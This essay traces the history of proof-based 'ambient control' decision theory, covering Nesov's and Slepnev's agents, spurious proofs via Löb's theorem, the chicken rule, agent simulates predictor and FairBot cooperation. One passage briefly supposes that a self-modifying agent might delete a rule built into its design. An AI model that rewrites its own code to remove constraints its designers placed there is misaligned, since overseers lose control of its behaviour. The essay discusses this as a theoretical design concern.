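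A consistent agent can't act on a moral argument here. If it proved [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1] and then output 1, A = 1 would be a theorem, so U = 1 would be one too, and ZFC would settle the hypothesis, which it doesn't. The agent instead does whatever its program specifies when the search finds nothing. It loses no utility by doing so in this case, because its action makes no difference.

In other cases, the agent can choose a worse action as a result. Suppose action 1 gives 10, and action 2 gives 20 if the hypothesis holds and 15 if it doesn't. The agent can prove [A = 1 ⇒ U = 10], but it can't prove an exact utility for action 2, for the reason just given. It therefore takes action 1, although action 2 is better either way. No utility function exists either, since the second condition fails for action 2. We could repair this by letting the agent use statements such as [A = 2 ⇒ U ≥ 15].

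If action 2 gives either 20 or 0, bounds don't help. The agent would need a way to weigh the two cases, such as the probabilities that Wei Dai's mathematical intuition module was meant to provide. More proofs won't settle which case holds, because the axioms are compatible with both.

### Syntactic preference and the ontology problem

Before he wrote either post, Nesov was already looking for a notion of preference that doesn't depend on a correct picture of the world. He wanted to define human preference exactly enough for an AI to pursue it, and one obstacle was what he called the ontology problem. People express what they want in terms of the world as they understand it, and their understanding may be wrong. For instance, a wish for certain particles to be in certain places has no clear meaning if particles turn out not to have exact places.

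In an April 2010 comment thread, Nesov proposed to get around this with "syntactic preference", an ordering of the agent's possible strategies, where a strategy is the agent's complete outward behaviour. If the agent is software on an ordinary computer, we can describe its possible strategies mathematically without knowing any physics. We can then interpret the ordering by placing the agent among all possible world programs and restating the ranking of strategies as a ranking of what happens in those programs, without asking whether any of them is the real world.

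The October essay also leaves physics out of the formal definition, but it no longer starts from a ranking of strategies. Instead, the agent derives a utility function F from the axioms, and F ranks the strategies if an action is a choice of strategy. In the April thread, Nesov mentioned that he had already written to a mailing list about a related idea, recovering the dependence on strategy from a constant expression.

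Wei Dai thought the approach worth exploring but saw two major problems. He suspected that reality consisted of all possible mathematical structures, and he wouldn't know his own preferences until he had worked out what that meant, so he asked how anyone could extract them before then. Nesov answered that a person may still know what process of discovery they want to follow, that this process can define their preference before anyone carries it out, and that the AI could do the rest of the work.

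Wei Dai also asked how to separate a person's true preferences from the effects of limited computing power and errors in the brain. Nesov replied that human preference is largely about consequences in the world, so an AI that had it would care about the condition of its own hardware. His reply explains how an AI might guard against its own faults, but not how to remove a person's faults from the preference.

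Wei Dai then wondered whether such an AI would merely simulate people, who would build another AI to work out their preferences, and so on. Nesov replied that there was no regress, because he had not yet described any way of extracting a preference. Another participant pointed out that the proposal didn't explain how to get from a person's program to that person's preference. Nesov suspected that outward behaviour was not enough and that one would have to look at how the person's mind computed that behaviour. He said his ideas about how to do this were too vague to share usefully.

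That left the question of why extraction should be easier than having people write down what they want. Nesov thought that human values were too complex to write out by hand and that the ontology problem would make the result rather useless anyway. Wei Dai suggested two other ways around the ontology problem. Researchers could study how people carry their preferences over from one picture of the world to another, or they could find the correct picture and translate human preferences into it. He also doubted that complex values required a complex specification. A person with the full range of human values might be willing to give up the others to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to experience pleasure, and could then succeed with that one simple goal. Nesov replied that nobody could know a simplified goal was good enough without a more precise way to judge this than people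 have. He wasn't confident that his own approach would lead anywhere, but called it "the best road I know about."

Nesov later gave up hope of extracting a preference exactly. He now thought preference was only one part of a decision problem, and that an agent might also have to judge the other parts, including its rules of inference. For example, it might be able to make its reasoning much faster, but with a tiny chance of inconsistency. It would refuse if it cared only about correctness, but faster reasoning might serve its other aims. A commenter objected that a human mind is finite, so a person with a complete description of their own mind would know what they cared about, except for logical consequences they hadn't yet worked out. Nesov answered that the objection assumes the person wants logic to settle the matter. The October definition relies on the same assumption, since UX defines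 a preference only relative to the background theory S, and someone has to choose S first.

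## When the agent finds the wrong proofs, and what was done about it

The agent's action depends on which statements it proves first, as well as on its background theory. Two provers can start from the same axioms, prove only true statements, and still lead the agent to different actions. The October essay assumes that the agent finds the moral arguments its designer had in mind. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, returned to Newcomb's problem to show what can happen when it doesn't.

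Suppose the agent acts as soon as it has one moral argument for each action, and its prover happens to list these two first:

- [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0]
- [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000]

The agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. Since it doesn't take one box, A = 1 is false, so [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0] is true and the prover has made no mistake. If the prover had started with [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000] instead, the agent would have taken one box, and every statement on the list would again have been true. A spurious proof is a proof of a statement like [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0], which is true only because the agent doesn't take the action.

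Slepnev's original agent avoids this problem because it checks every proof up to a maximum length before it acts. If its theory is consistent and the limit is high enough, it finds only the intended payoff for each action.

The limit has to be long enough, but Slepnev later complained that it was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program alone. Removing the limit doesn't help, because an agent that searches without one still has to stop at some statement, which may be spurious.

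The October essay has the same gap. Its argument that the agent can't prove its own action applies only while the agent "isn't out of time". In the comments on *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, Nesov explained that this condition stood for the agent continuing to look for moral arguments, and that formalising it was the first open problem on the essay's list. The agent above that takes both boxes runs out of time in this sense, because it acts before it can find the contradiction. Other problems on the list concerned instrumental values and agents in games. One reader suggested adding the shortcuts that real agents take, such as ignoring situations in which two strategies have the same result, though the reader's attempts to formalise this had lost at Newcomb's problem.

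### Proofs that make themselves true

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that an agent can find the wrong proofs even if its prover doesn't list theorems in a perverse order. Under the theorem, if a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the theorem in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields some amount x and taking the $10 yields some amount y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

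1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. P is then true, because the $5 is worth 5 and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. The agent's theory can reproduce this reasoning from the code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

A longer search doesn't correct this error, because the agent makes it only when the search is long enough. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their design favours the $5, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. An agent that looks for any pair of payoffs, starting with the shortest proofs, will take the $10, because the honest proofs are very short here. But if we replace the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to follow, the honest proofs get longer, while a spurious proof can bypass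 the complicated code.

Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and another contributor asked for a formal example, and Slepnev gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In it, a separate program gives the agent a proof that a certain action is best, and the agent takes that action if the proof is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The program searches for a proof that action 1 is best and, by Löb's theorem, finds one. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on just any mathematical intuition module that returns valid arguments, because valid arguments can make it do anything.

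This can happen without anyone intending it. Slepnev imagined a long computation in the branch that pays 10, and a prover that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs. Such a prover could reach the spurious argument for action 1 first. If the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly, but for a spurious reason.

### Playing chicken with the universe

By then Slepnev had already published a way to block spurious proofs without a length limit. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, from December 2011, develops an idea he credited to Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary program can do. The agent uses it to ask whether a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, proves a given statement. A program that searches for a proof of the statement stops only if there is one,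 so the oracle can answer at once. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves [A = a ⇒ U = u]. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had stated it that April: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle to their mailing list, Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much neater result there than it had for agents with limited time.

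Slepnev used two lemmas to prove that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that S proves [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000]. As before, both implications follow from the world program alone.

The other lemma is that S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it also proved [A = 1 ⇒ U = 42]. Then A = 1 would imply that U is both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

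If S is sound, the agent never uses step 1 to choose an action. The rule works by limiting what S can prove about the agent. It also ensures that the agent can't prove any of its possible actions impossible, which Nesov's uniqueness result for utility functions assumes. But S can't prove the second lemma, because a proof that S fails to prove something would also show that S is consistent.

The model defines a good decision in a deterministic world, where the agent takes only one action and every conditional about what follows from the others is vacuously true. The agent takes an action if S proves it optimal, so optimality is relative to S. In Slepnev's words, the oracle keeps determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

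A reader suggested detecting the spurious statements directly instead, by rejecting "if P then Q" when the easiest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q on its own. Another participant replied that a malicious change to the formal system could make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee would depend on the exact order of the proofs. The reader also suggested trusting statements that are provable without looking at the agent's code, as in the first lemma. But the world program may not mark where the agent is. The oracle agent can handle a scrambled version of the world program if S can prove the two equivalent, so it keeps the ability Nesov had wanted for world2().

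### A version without the oracle

In March 2012, Nesov adapted the rule to an agent that could actually run. He started from the standard argument that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a predictor existed, a program could simulate it, see the prediction about itself, and do the opposite. Nesov calls this the diagonal step. An agent can use this step against any predictor it has the resources to simulate, including its own prover.

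Without an oracle, the agent can't stop its theory from proving what it will do, because the record of its run is such a proof. But it only has to keep the prediction out of reach until it acts. Nesov's method assumes that the prover goes through proofs in order of length, and it uses three numbers:

- L is the greatest length of the intended proofs, which in Newcomb's problem are the proofs that one box gives 1,000,000 and two give 1,000.
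- N is the number of steps the prover needs to go through all proofs up to length L.
- M is a larger number of steps, enough to go through all proofs slightly longer than 2L.

Suppose the agent first runs its prover for N steps and, if it finds a proof that it will take a certain action, does something else. If its theory is sound, it finds no such proof, so it can't learn its decision before it has the intended proofs. But it could still find a spurious argument in those N steps if refuting the argument's premise took slightly more than N.

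Nesov therefore extends the check to M steps. If the agent could prove both [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0] and [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000] within N steps, it could join the two proofs and add a few lines to refute A = 1. If the intended proofs take at most 1,000 symbols, for example, the refutation would take a little over 2,000. The check would find this refutation and the agent would take one box, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. A sound theory therefore yields no spurious argument in the first N steps, and the agent decides as intended.

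The method gives the same guarantee as the oracle, but it requires knowing L. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that the thresholds are part of the agent's code, so raising them might lengthen proofs about the agent and thus raise L. For some agents, no threshold might be high enough. Nesov agreed this was possible. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the intended proofs don't depend on the agent's code. The finite version therefore makes "isn't out of time" precise when someone can bound the length of the intended proofs in advance, but it gives no way to find that bound in an unfamiliar world.

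### Whether the agent needs the rule

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether an agent could avoid spurious proofs just by searching in a better order. His agent has a provability oracle and a list of utilities to try for each action. For each action, it records the first utility on the list that Peano arithmetic proves for that action. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves every utility for that action, so the agent records the first one on the list.

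The order in which the agent tries possible utilities can ruin its decision. In the five-and-ten problem, say the agent first tries to prove that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 0. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent takes the $5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then record utilities of 5 and 0, and take the $5. So "the agent takes the $5" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

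The agent avoids this problem by putting infinity, or the highest possible utility, first in every list. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record that top value for the action and take it. Peano arithmetic is sound, so this cannot happen. Putting the highest value first is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search order guarantees the best action whatever the true utilities are, but the theorem covers only agents with an oracle and a fixed search order, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the action.

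He still found the rule unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and an agent that could rewrite its own code might delete the rule. The rule also does not carry over easily to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in the framework he considered, this might only force such actions to have an infinitesimal probability.

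### Weak predictors and unequal players

The chicken rule keeps the agent from predicting its own action, but not from predicting anyone else's. This matters in a variant of Newcomb's problem called agent simulates predictor (ASP), where the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor has to predict this and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent ends up almost $1,000,000 worse off because it has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

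In his March post, Nesov sketches a remedy. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box only if it succeeds. The agent runs its prover for a small number of steps, and takes both boxes if it finds a proof that the predictor will fill the opaque one. Taking both would contradict the predictor's proof, so if both reason soundly, the agent's short search finds no proof. This may keep the agent simple enough for the predictor to understand.

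Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't simply predict that the agent would take both boxes. Wei Dai objected that a simulation of the predictor is itself a proof of what the predictor does, so a powerful agent was bound to find it. Nesov answered that the agent would decide long before then, once it had proved that the predictor would fill the box if the agent took only that box. Wei Dai also asked how the agent could tell which parts of the world were opponents to hide from itself. Nesov speculated that it might hide all sorts of facts from itself, as long as it could still predict them from an assumption about its own action. He suggested that making a fact unpredictable in this way might be what it means to gain control over it. This would define ambient control, but he left it as a suggestion and listed a proof for ASP among his open problems.

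Games between unequal players caused similar trouble. The oracle agent handles the Prisoner's Dilemma easily if both players run the same program and face the same payoffs. A participant in the discussion of the oracle model called the case of different programs moderately difficult and said that when the payoffs differ, "we have no foothold at all." In such games, the agent may find no provable utility for some action at step 2. A reader proposed counting the missing utility as 0, but Slepnev didn't want to call the resulting agent optimal.

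### Cooperation by proof

Researchers applied these methods mainly to the Prisoner's Dilemma once they stopped having the agent compare payoffs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code and act on what they can prove about each other. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

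Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves that they cooperate, each finds the proof and cooperates. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that they cooperate. Slepnev had found this proof earlier, in an unpublished draft. The two programs don't need the same source code, whereas older designs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no opponent can get FairBot to cooperate while defecting against it.

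FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot would gain by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if its opponent provably cooperates with it and provably defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot does so only if Peano arithmetic does not prove that DefectBot cooperates.

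Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory definition of the best program. If two programs of this type ever behave differently, some third program of the same type will cooperate with one and defect against the other. They also left open how to handle games with several good outcomes, which programs like FairBot turn into bargaining problems but do not resolve. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) later extended the approach to programs with limited resources.

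In announcing *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire traced the work to LessWrong's attempts to formalise decision theory. Barasz and colleagues thank Nesov for comments and cite Slepnev's draft, but they don't cite Nesov's October essay. The clearest links to the essay are in Nesov's own writing. His wiki entry lists it just before the halting-oracle model, and his 2012 post refers readers back to its account of what an agent can prove. The essay's first reception was modest, and one commenter wrote that it didn't "seem to introduce a lot of new concepts".

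### From proofs to probabilities

Demski and Garrabrant placed the failure of these agents within the broader study of agents that are part of the world they act on. The open problem, which they call logical counterfactuals, is how an agent should reason about taking one action when it can prove that it will take another.

Demski and Garrabrant also considered whether randomness could help. An agent that sometimes takes a random action, at moments it can't predict, can learn what each action leads to. For example, the agent could switch actions whenever it is too sure what it will do, much as the chicken rule requires. But a random action can have different consequences from the same action taken as a settled policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. The interviewer might not notice a rare random theft,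 but would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing. An agent that learned only from random thefts would conclude that stealing is a good policy.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes how researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, moved from proofs to methods that use probabilities, including logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. This partly removed the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to an agent's trust in its own reasoning, but it also removed the cooperation that FairBot got from the theorem. The post proposes a replacement, a program that cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to.

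The move to probabilities has continued. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents preserve their own properties over time, and study several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility instead of proving that their actions meet a standard. Game theorists still study proof-based cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot and Löb's theorem, while in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses programs that simulate each other. Such work mostly avoids the problem of logical counterfactuals, because a game theorist can compare programs by substituting one for another from outside the game, whereas Nesov's agent has to evaluate its actions from within.

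The word "ambient" has largely fallen out of use. Slepnev presented his later models as versions of UDT, as did Benson-Tilsen. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a recent LessWrong post, asked how to evaluate a probability distribution over outcomes. Readers often answered in terms of UDT, updatelessness or functional decision theory, a successor to TDT. The post still quotes Wei Dai's description of expected utility as a placeholder.
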